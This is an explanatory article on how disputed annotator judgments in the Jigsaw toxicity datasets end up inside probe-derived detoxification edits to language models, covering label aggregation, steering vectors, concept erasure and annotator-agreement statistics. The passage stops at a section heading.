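# Whose judgment is encoded when language-model edits are built from disputed offensiveness labels

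## How do people's judgments of offensiveness end up inside a language model?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Much of that text comes from the web, so the model also picks up insults, slurs and threats, which developers call toxicity. Methods that reduce such output are called detoxification, and some of them directly change the numbers inside the model. Researchers take comments that people have sorted into toxic and not toxic, look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that separates the two groups, and then weaken that pattern. This takes little computing power and often works well, but the result depends on how people sorted the comments, and people disagree about which comments are toxic.

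### One comment, from votes to an edit

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. One comment in Hugging Face's *Civil Comments*, a public copy of the plugin's archive, opens "This is a great story. Man." The writer then wonders whether the person who once yelled an obscene "shut up" at the man in the story ever heard it. The comment contains a swear word, but the writer is quoting it and doesn't seem to be attacking anyone.

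Annotators (people who label texts, here as toxic or not) judged this comment, and the file gives the share who called it toxic as 0.44. It also gives the shares who found it insulting (0.32) and obscene (0.293333). The last figure is possible only if the number of annotators was 75 or a multiple of 75. If there were 75, then 33 called the comment toxic and 42 did not.

A classifier needs one target per comment, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the 75 votes into a single value, which is called aggregation. The usual rule produces a hard label, a single class for each text, normally the majority's choice. The great-story comment becomes "not toxic", and the label omits the 33 dissenting votes. The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each class, here 0.44 toxic and 0.56 not toxic. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) tried both in *Ex Machina*,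 a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. If 7 of 10 annotators saw an attack, the hard label was "attack" and the soft label was 0.7. Annotators disagreed on most comments in their data.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each position in the text as a list of numbers called the hidden state. GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the text is toxic. Training adjusts the weights to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. For the great-story comment, training pushes the probability toward 0 with a hard label and toward 0.44 with a soft label.

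The probe's weights are also a list of 1,024 numbers, so they define a direction in the same space as the hidden states. Researchers treat this direction as representing toxicity. The further a hidden state moves in this direction, the higher the probe's toxicity score.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a dataset of labelled comments to change what GPT-2 medium writes. They averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over each comment and used the averages to train a probe, which classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Then, as the model generated text, they subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the model's last-layer hidden state. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.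 A change of this kind is a probe-derived edit, or edit for short. Other edits permanently alter the model's weights, which changes the hidden states in turn.

Each comment's label shifts the 1,024 numbers a little, and nobody can recover an individual vote from the result. The edit then applies these combined judgments to whatever the model writes, including text on subjects that no annotator saw.

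### The two Jigsaw datasets

Many toxicity probes, including the one just described, are trained on labels published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse and disinformation. Jigsaw released two large collections of labeled comments through contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The collections differ in where the comments came from and in how much of the labelers' voting they preserve, though people often call either one "the Jigsaw dataset".

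The older collection comes from English Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Its documentation refers to the method of Wulczyn and colleagues, who drew on 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments contained a personal attack, so they added a larger batch written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacks. At least ten annotators on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower labelled each comment for personal attacks. A companion release on Figshare, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains toxicity labels for over 100,000 comments. Multiple CrowdFlower workers marked each comment as a toxic or healthy contribution, and the release includes some demographic data about the workers.

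For the Kaggle contest, Jigsaw published much less detailed labels. According to the dataset documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, each of the 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments carries a 0 or a 1 that records whether the majority of annotators found it toxic. The dataset doesn't include the share of annotators who found a comment toxic or their individual votes. People who build edits still use this version. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained separate probes on it for insults, threats and other categories, and counted 15,294 toxic comments in the training data, a little under 10%. Lee and colleagues cite the same contest but put its size at 561,808 comments, which matches neither the training set nor the training and test sets combined, so it is unclear exactly which labels shaped their direction.

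Civil Comments, the newer collection, holds about two million comments that readers posted between 2015 and 2017 on roughly 50 English-language news sites. The company that ran the commenting platform made its archive public when it shut down. Commenters had rated one another's civility, but Jigsaw later obtained the separate toxicity labels from workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight. The people who judged the great-story comment were therefore probably not regulars of the site where it appeared.

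Annotators answered the prompt "Rate the toxicity of the comment", according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw paper that introduced the data, lists the possible answers as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The published score is the number of positive answers divided by the number of annotators. Unless Jigsaw counted "Hard to Say" as a positive answer, it lowers the score as much as "Not Toxic" does.

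Sources give different figures for how many people judged each comment. The benchmark paper gives ten, with more than a hundred for some comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* reported three to ten, with up to thousands for some. The first training example in Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* had four. The vote-by-vote file allows a better estimate. In *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) counted 15,855,266 judgments by 8,899 annotators on 1,804,874 comments, an average of 8.8 judgments per comment and nearly 1,800 per annotator. The heavily judged comments raise the per-comment average, so many comments must have received fewer votes than the average.

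The contest converted shares to yes-or-no labels by counting a comment as toxic if its score was 0.5 or higher. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of the comments are toxic. The great-story comment, at 0.44, is in the other 92%, along with comments that no annotator objected to.

Disaggregated labels are released separately for each annotator, before any aggregation. Both collections exist in this form, though not in the files most people download first.

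| Release | Comments | What comes with each comment | Individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Kaggle contest | 159,571 training, 63,978 test | 0 or 1, by majority | No |
| Wikipedia Talk Labels: Toxicity | Over 100,000 | Each annotator's label, some demographic data | Yes |
| Civil Comments, main file | 1,804,874 training, 194,640 test | Share of annotators, from 0 to 1 | No |
| Civil Comments, annotation file | 1,804,874 | Each annotator's label | Yes |
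| Civil Comments, sample labelled again in 2022 | 25,500 | 15 labels from three groups of annotators | Yes |

The last row is from *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three groups of annotators, one African American, one LGBTQ and one of people who were neither, and collected five labels per comment from each group.

Jigsaw's labels also affect how researchers score edits. Lee and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer that Jigsaw built on datasets like these. The drop from 0.453 to 0.245 is therefore good evidence that the edit moved the model's output toward what Jigsaw's annotators accept, but weaker evidence that the output became more acceptable to people who judge differently.

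### Annotators, instruction writers and engineers

Asking whose judgment is encoded can mean asking who the 33 and the 42 annotators were, and whether 75 other people would have split the same way. Little public information is available about the Civil Comments annotators. Hugging Face's page for the contest data still has a placeholder under "Who are the annotators?" The Wikipedia release includes more information about its annotators, and the 2022 sample was designed to let researchers compare groups of annotators.

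The labels can also reflect the judgment of the people who wrote the instructions. Under Jigsaw's definition, annotators predict whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, rather than report whether it offended them. Someone who didn't mind the swear word in the great-story comment could still have voted "toxic" because they guessed that others would mind. The instruction writers also decide how much context annotators see. Looking back on the Wikipedia labels, Jigsaw said that judges saw single comments without any context and rarely found the task easy. If annotators also saw the great-story comment without context, they couldn't have known who "him" was.

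Wulczyn and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question they asked annotators on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is sound practice for getting reliable data, but it means that part of the agreement in the final labels comes from the choice of wording. They also screened annotators with their own test questions and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right. This excluded only about the worst 2% of contributors, many of them presumably careless, so I doubt it changed the votes much.

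Goyal and colleagues screened candidates more strictly, requiring them to answer at least 75% of 50 questions correctly. The recruiting firm then picked the most accurate candidates. The researchers left out ambiguous questions about the groups under study because including them would have meant declaring one answer correct.

Finally, the question can be about the engineer who turns votes into labels. If the engineer lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the great-story comment becomes toxic, although no annotator has changed their mind. The rule for ties also matters. Another comment in the file, which calls the people in a news story deluded, scores exactly 0.5, so it is toxic under the Civil Comments rule but would not be under the Wikipedia rule, which requires a majority.

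Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, handled the same data differently. Before training, they removed every comment that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because agreement on them was low. This rule removes the great-story comment and "Mormons have had a complicated relationship with federal law", which scores 0.3. But it only removes disputed comments when a sizeable minority saw toxicity, not when a sizeable minority saw none. A comment that calls a group of armed protesters terrorists scores 0.6 and stays in, although 40% of its annotators did not call it toxic.

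Jigsaw came to doubt the majority vote. In the text for a later contest, it acknowledged that each person may have their own bar for toxicity and that majority voting "discards meaningful information", and it asked annotators which of two comments was worse instead. The 0-or-1 Wikipedia file is still in use, and anyone who trains a probe on it adopts a threshold that Jigsaw chose for a comment-classification contest. An engineer who starts from the Civil Comments shares can move the threshold, and one who starts from the individual votes can also weight some annotators more than others. Changing the question that the annotators answered would require new labelling.

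## How is a probe turned into an edit, and what does the edit remove?

Once each comment has a single label, researchers can compute a direction from the labelled comments and use it to edit the model. They can do this in several ways, and the edits remove somewhat different things even when the labels are identical.

### Subtracting the probe's direction

Lee and colleagues used the most direct method. Their probe takes $\bar h$, a comment's average last-layer hidden state, and estimates

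$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum $w \cdot \bar h$ into a probability. The probe's 94% accuracy comes from the tenth of the comments that they held back for testing. In symbols, their edit replaces the last-layer hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A larger $\alpha$ removes more toxicity but damages the text. They measured the damage as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and settled on a strength that raised it from 21.7 to 23.56.

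GPT-2 scores each word in its vocabulary as a possible next word by comparing the word's vector $e$ with the last hidden state $h$. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the edit changes that score from $e \cdot h$ to $e \cdot h - \alpha\,(e \cdot w)$. Each word therefore gets a fixed penalty or bonus, whatever the text is about. Of the six vocabulary items closest to $w$, five are obscenities or sexual insults, so the edit mainly suppresses swearing. If the model were writing the great-story comment, the quoted obscenity would get the same penalty as if it were aimed at another reader.

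Lee and colleagues also used the probe to search inside the model. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a feed-forward block containing 4,096 fixed vectors $v_i$, and the block adds a weighted mix of them to the hidden state:

$$\text{FF}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The weights $m_i$ depend on the current hidden state. The researchers ranked all the $v_i$ by cosine similarity to $w$, which measures how closely two vectors align, and kept the top 128. Some of these vectors lie close to obscenities. Others lie close to words of harsh criticism, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one vector and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" for another. Reasonable annotators can disagree about a comment that uses such words. Annotators split evenly on the comment from the previous section that calls people in a news story deluded.

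Subtracting one of the obscenity vectors lowered the toxicity score only to 0.305, while subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245. With the obscenity vector subtracted, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with "work".

### Writing the direction into the weights

Subtraction adds a step each time the model produces a word. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) instead made a single change to the weights of LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer Meta model. Their probe, also trained on Jigsaw comments, has one row of weights for non-toxic text and one for toxic text. It computes $\text{softmax}(W\bar h)$, which turns the two rows' scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and it classified 89.75% of test comments correctly.

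In LLaMA2, a gate controls each feed-forward vector. The gate is a row of weights $g_i$, and the vector contributes more when $g_i \cdot h$ is large. The model has 352,256 such rows. Wang and colleagues compared every row with the toxic direction $w$ and selected the 16,384 that pointed most nearly the opposite way, about 512 per layer. They then changed each selected row to

$$g_i' = g_i + \alpha w$$

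Although the edit is meant to detoxify the model, it adds the toxic direction to the selected gates, because these gates are normally closed when the hidden state is toxic. After the edit, $g_i' \cdot h$ grows with $w \cdot h$, so they start to open in toxic contexts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the vectors behind these gates would pull the hidden state away from toxicity. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because a gate's direction doesn't determine the direction of the vector it controls, but their measurements support it. The original probe's error on toxic comments rose from 0.259 to 0.365 after the edit, which means the hidden states for these comments had moved away from the toxic side.

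They tested the edit on the challenge prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which Lee and colleagues also used, and on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of subtler hate speech about social groups. In the table of results, lower is better in every column except general ability, which is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method on LLaMA2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts (%) | ToxiGen | General ability | Perplexity |
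|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 | 10.5 |
| Training on preferred and rejected texts (DPO) | 8.50 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Adding or subtracting weight changes from fine-tuning (task vector) | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6 | 73.5 | 35.6 | 6.16 |
| Activating selected feed-forward vectors | 38.9 | 71.9 | 34.2 | 6.84 |
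| Subtracting the probe, as Lee and colleagues did | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Model Surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |

Model Surgery had the lowest toxicity on both tests and lost little general ability. Subtracting the probe's direction did far more damage to LLaMA2 than the small rise in GPT-2's perplexity would suggest. LLaMA2 is an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but two further results bear on where an edit's effect comes from. When Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a random direction, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 41.2%. When they kept the probe but added it to random gate rows, toxicity fell to 15.0%, so the direction learned from the labels accounted for most of the reduction on that test. The choice of rows mattered much more on ToxiGen, where random rows left the score at 74.5.

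Ordinary fine-tuning made the ToxiGen score worse. Wang and colleagues blame Jigsaw's labels, saying that some toxic texts in the dataset are labeled "nontoxic". They therefore disagree with most of the annotators who judged those texts. They trained their own probe on the same dataset.

One of their examples shows the effect of increasing an edit's strength. The prompt describes a feminist berating a man in front of an audience and "calling him a". The unedited model continues with "sexist pig" and "misogynist". At moderate strength, the model drops "pig" but keeps the accusation of sexism. At higher strength, the man becomes "sick" and "dangerous", and at the highest he is a "suffering male". The edit removed the insult first and then the criticism in this example, but a single prompt can't establish a pattern.

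### Using the difference of means

A researcher can also skip the probe. Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state of the comments labelled toxic and $\mu_0$ the average of the rest. The difference of means is

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the edit subtracts a multiple of it, $h' = h - \alpha d$. In this role $d$ is a steering vector.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved a sense in which this choice is the best one. Suppose each toxic text has a non-toxic partner, with hidden states $h_-$ and $h_+$, and the aim is to find one fixed vector $v$ that moves the first as close as possible to the second. The vector that minimizes the average squared distance

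$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

is the average of the differences, which here equals $-d$. It doesn't matter how the texts are paired, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. The theorem concerns averages only, so the vector may suit a particular comment badly. It also takes the labels as given, and a different set of labels would have a different best vector.

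Im and Li also show that a classifier trained from scratch first moves in nearly the direction of $d$ and can then drift away. A probe's direction therefore tends to be similar to the difference of means, but not identical.

With hard labels, every comment in a class has equal weight in that class's average, whether its annotators were unanimous or nearly tied. The Wikipedia contest file has more than nine non-toxic comments for each toxic one, so one comment labelled toxic moves $d$ more than nine times as far as one labelled non-toxic.

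### Concept erasure

Steering pushes hidden states along a direction by a set amount. Concept erasure is stricter and aims to remove everything in them that a linear classifier could use to predict the label.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this by repeated projection. They trained a linear classifier, scaled its direction $w$ to length 1, and removed each hidden state's component along it:

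$$h' = (I - ww^\top)\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Afterwards $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every text, so that classifier can no longer tell the texts apart. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so the researchers trained a new classifier on the projected vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. The method is called iterative null-space projection, after the null space of a classifier, which is the set of vectors that it scores as zero.

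Their main test concerned gender in word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it correctly 85.0% of the time. The vectors still contained gender information in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that so many rounds are unnecessary. In that 2022 paper, a single projection along the difference of means protected gender about as well as the 35 rounds. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step can be enough. They showed that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state, and that this happens exactly when the hidden states and the labels have zero covariance. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together.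 For a label $z$ that is 1 for toxic and 0 otherwise, with a share $p$ of comments labelled toxic, it is

$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

which is the difference of means multiplied by a constant.

LEACE is the transformation that brings this covariance to zero while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Let $\mu$ be the overall average hidden state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much they vary in each direction. For a yes-or-no label, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the general formula simplifies to

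$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

The fraction measures how far a hidden state lies toward the toxic side, giving less weight to directions in which all texts vary a lot. The formula subtracts that amount along $d$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the hidden states average to zero and vary equally in all directions, this reduces to removing the component along $d$.

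Neither $\mu$ nor $\Sigma$ depends on the labels, so the annotators influence the result only through the direction of $d$. Two groups of annotators could disagree about thousands of comments and still produce the same erasure if their disagreements cancel out in the averages, while fewer but consistent disagreements could produce a different one.

Erasure is guaranteed to work only on the labels and texts used to compute it, and it doesn't stop a model from writing insults. It can also remove too much, weakening other labels that tend to occur with the erased one, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found with image models. Ravfogel and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues tested their methods on labels such as gender and part of speech, so their results don't show how much erasure would reduce toxic text.

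Related projections have reduced toxicity, though. ProFS, described in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), computes several toxic directions from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and collects them in a matrix $V$. It then replaces a feed-forward output matrix $M$ with $(I - VV^\top)M$, so the block can no longer write along those directions. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports lower toxicity than ProFS using a single set of directions for all layers, which generally takes up less than 1% of the hidden space. The algorithm in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) selects candidate directions by their overlap with a toxic vocabulary, so the edit depends on whoever decides which words are toxic as well as on the people who labelled the texts.

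### Detoxification in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested probes on newer models and looked for flaws in the idea of a single toxic direction. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes on Jigsaw comments for GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered toxicity in all four models, for example from 0.496 to 0.335 in Llama. DPO, which trains a model to prefer one text in a pair over the other, lowered it further in all four, reaching 0.241 in Llama.

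DPO isn't an independent standard here because Jigsaw's labels shaped both methods. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic half of the training pairs by steering GPT-2 with their own probe, and Yang and colleagues reused those pairs.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether toxicity is concentrated in a few neurons (a neuron here is one feed-forward vector and its weight). They took the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe and gave them the activity they have after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. They also slightly adjusted 55% of all neurons, up or down depending on whether each pointed toward or away from the probe's direction. This matched or beat DPO in every model, but somewhat reduced the overlap between the model's text and real Wikipedia sentences.

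They also tried the adjustment without labelled comments, using the difference between the average vector of five swear words and that of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". When they adjusted 60% of the neurons, this direction lowered Llama's score to 0.258 and Mistral's to 0.162, compared with 0.183 and 0.098 for the probe. The probe lowered the scores further, but ten hand-picked words achieved most of the reduction. This suggests that scores on the usual benchmark depend mainly on removing swear words. If so, a good score is weak evidence of how an edit treats disputed comments that contain none.

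Cho and colleagues found that a single probe works less well for rare kinds of toxicity. The Wikipedia contest file has 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 attacks on identity and 478 threats. They sorted RealToxicityPrompts by category and subtracted a single probe's direction from GPT-2 Large. Toxicity fell by nearly half for obscenity and insults, by 41% for threats and by 32% for identity attacks. They describe the single probe as failing on the rare categories, which overstates the difference.

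Their own method, DAPI, trains four probes for these categories and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of them. At each word, it subtracts the probe direction most similar to the current hidden state, unless none has a positive similarity. This lowered the toxicity score from 0.4153 to 0.0892, compared with 0.2241 for a single probe, and hardly changed perplexity. The vocabulary items closest to the identity-attack probe were "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", none of which is an insult. Subtracting this direction makes the model less likely to name these groups, whatever it would have written about them.

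Other researchers vary the strength of the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate, a second small probe that estimates how toxic the current hidden state is:

$$g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

$\theta$ and $b$ are the gate's learned weights. The method (DSAS), combined with difference-of-means steering, gives $h' = h - \alpha\, g(h)\, d$, so the edit is strong when the gate's value is near 1 and almost absent when it is near 0. The comparison used settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 3%. On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7B), toxic output fell from 29.39% to 14.19% with difference-of-means steering alone and to 9.79% with the gate added. On Google's Gemma 2 (2B), it fell from 18.53% to 4.51% without the gate and to 3.48% with it.

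The labels now affect both the direction of the edit and when it applies. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for the direction and another 32 for the gate, all from RealToxicityPrompts. Each toxic sentence therefore makes up about 3% of the toxic average, compared with less than 0.01% for one toxic comment in the Wikipedia file, so a handful of disputed sentences could noticeably change the edit. Perspective API supplies the toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts, so the judgments behind these sentences probably come indirectly from Jigsaw's annotators.

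Later methods are more selective. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which numbers in the hidden state to change at each step. On Gemma-3 (4B), toxic output fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone and to 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. *CausalDetox* (2026) computes a new direction for each input from the most similar labelled examples, on the grounds that toxic language is too varied for a single direction. The edit to a sentence therefore depends on who labelled the texts that resemble it.

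### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's accuracy is the share of test comments for which its prediction matches the recorded label. That label combines annotators' judgments, so a probe with 90% accuracy reproduces the combined judgment for nine comments in ten. This accuracy doesn't show that the probe's direction matches toxicity as any particular group understands it.

If a group disagreed with the recorded label on 40 of 1,000 test comments, a probe that followed the group's judgment perfectly would score 96%, higher than the 94% of Lee and colleagues' probe. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a probe has learned the majority's view or this group's.

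The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. In the Wikipedia contest file, 90.4% of the training comments are non-toxic, so a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would be 90.4% accurate. Cho and colleagues held back a tenth of this file for testing, and their single probe scored 91%. If the held-back comments had the same mix, the probe barely beat that classifier. Wang and colleagues' 89.75% is much more impressive if half of their test comments were toxic than if a tenth were. Yet Cho and colleagues' probe still cut toxicity by almost half when used as an edit, so accuracy is also a poor guide to an edit's strength.

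### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Methods that subtract a probe's direction assume that a direction good for detecting toxicity is also good for reducing it. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this kind of assumption on three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using truthfulness and sentiment rather than toxicity. They compared a whole family of directions,

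$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how much the hidden states vary within each class. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula plays down directions in which texts with the same label already differ a lot, which helps detection. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches the plain difference of means. To compare directions fairly, they measured each one's steering effect at the same level of disturbance to neutral text.

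In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. A search across layers gave the same pattern in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them steered better than either. Much of that advantage disappeared when the texts for detecting and steering matched.

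These results may not carry over to toxicity, and Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training probes. But the detoxification experiments of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mostly agree with these results. Without the gate, difference-of-means steering left less toxicity than steering along a classifier's direction on all three models (for example, 14.19% against 18.76% on the larger Qwen model). With the gate, it left less on two of the three.

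If the pattern holds for toxicity, a developer who wants the strongest edit should prefer a direction close to the difference of means. The difference of means includes every feature on which the two groups of comments differ on average, even ones that no annotator objected to.

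## How much do annotators disagree, and does disagreement follow demographic lines?

Who labelled the comments behind an edit matters mainly if different groups of careful annotators would have labelled them differently. Researchers have tested this on datasets that keep individual votes, and found that annotators agree only modestly better than chance. Some racial, religious and age groups differ on average, but an annotator's demographic profile barely helps predict how that person will vote.

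### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators choose the same label. It can mislead when most texts are harmless. Suppose two people label ten comments, and both call one toxic, both call seven harmless, and they split on the other two. They agree on 80%, but only 4 of their 20 labels are "toxic", so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions.

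Krippendorff's alpha, which the academic Klaus Krippendorff devised, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels and dealt them out to the comments again. In the example $D_o$ is 2/10, or 0.2. The chance that two labels drawn from the 20 differ is

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 4 \times 16}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.337$$

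so alpha is $1 - 0.2/0.337$, or about 0.41. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than shuffling gives 0. On a rating scale, the formula can count the gap between 1 and 5 as worse than the gap between 1 and 2. It also works when different people label different texts, as they usually do in crowdsourcing. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values down to 0.667. Collections of toxicity labels fall far short of this.

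### Agreement on toxicity, offensiveness and safety

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic", and five people rated each comment. All five gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments. Among comments with a median rating of "Not at all toxic", all five agreed on only 28%. For example, two annotators rated a tweet mocking somebody as "a weirdo making memes online all day" very toxic, one rated it moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not at all toxic.

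Annotators who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on why. They could mark a toxic comment as an insult, an identity attack, profanity, a threat, sexual harassment or any combination of these. When all five annotators considered a comment toxic, they all chose the same combination only 0.4% of the time. An exact match among five people is a strict test, but chance-corrected agreement on the categories was also low, with a median of 0.10 across groups of five, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cho and colleagues' edit, which uses a separate probe for each kind of toxicity, depends on such distinctions.

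*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels on far fewer texts. In its DICES-350 part, 123 people in the US judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 judged conversations unsafe about a third of the time. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of all conversations, they judged the conversation unsafe and the majority did not, while in 4% the reverse was true.

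For POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) recruited annotators who mirrored the US population in sex, age and race. Of these, 262 rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a 1-to-5 scale, and another group rated the politeness of emails. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, 2025) calculated alpha for all of these collections.

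| Dataset and task | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity of comments | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | 0.27 |
| DICES-350, safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | 123 | 0.24 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness of comments | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| POPQUORN, politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 6.7 | 0.44 |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult texts, which probably lowered these figures. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues found that annotators agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective API scored below 0.1 and 80% of the time on those above 0.9, but only 65% of the time on those between 0.7 and 0.8. They then drew a fifth of their collection from that range and only a twentieth from each end of the scale. Pei and Jurgens also favoured borderline comments. These comments are still the important ones for an edit,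 because their labels are the ones that change when the annotators change.

A few votes aren't enough to settle such cases. In another pilot, ten people rated each of 200 comments. The share of raters calling a comment toxic was within 10% of its final value for only 37% of the comments after two ratings, and for 78% after five. Many comments in the Civil Comments collection have fewer than its average of 8.8 judgments, so some of their hard labels would probably change with a few more votes.

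Alpha also doesn't distinguish a mild spread of opinion from two opposed camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, proposed an opposition index for this purpose:

$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of annotators at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The index is 1 when half choose each end and 0 when either end has no annotators. One of their examples condemns men who use slurs for their girlfriends and quotes the slurs. Three annotators found it inoffensive, two found it offensive and nobody chose "maybe", so the index is 0.8. Like the great-story comment, this example repeats offensive words without aiming them at anyone.

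Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict from the text alone how much annotators would disagree. The best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.31 on Kumar and colleagues' comments to 0.45 on a collection of hate speech, and the models tended to underestimate disagreement on the most polarized comments. An engineer who has only hard labels, as in the Wikipedia contest file, therefore can't reliably tell from the text which comments annotators disagreed about.

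### Average differences between groups

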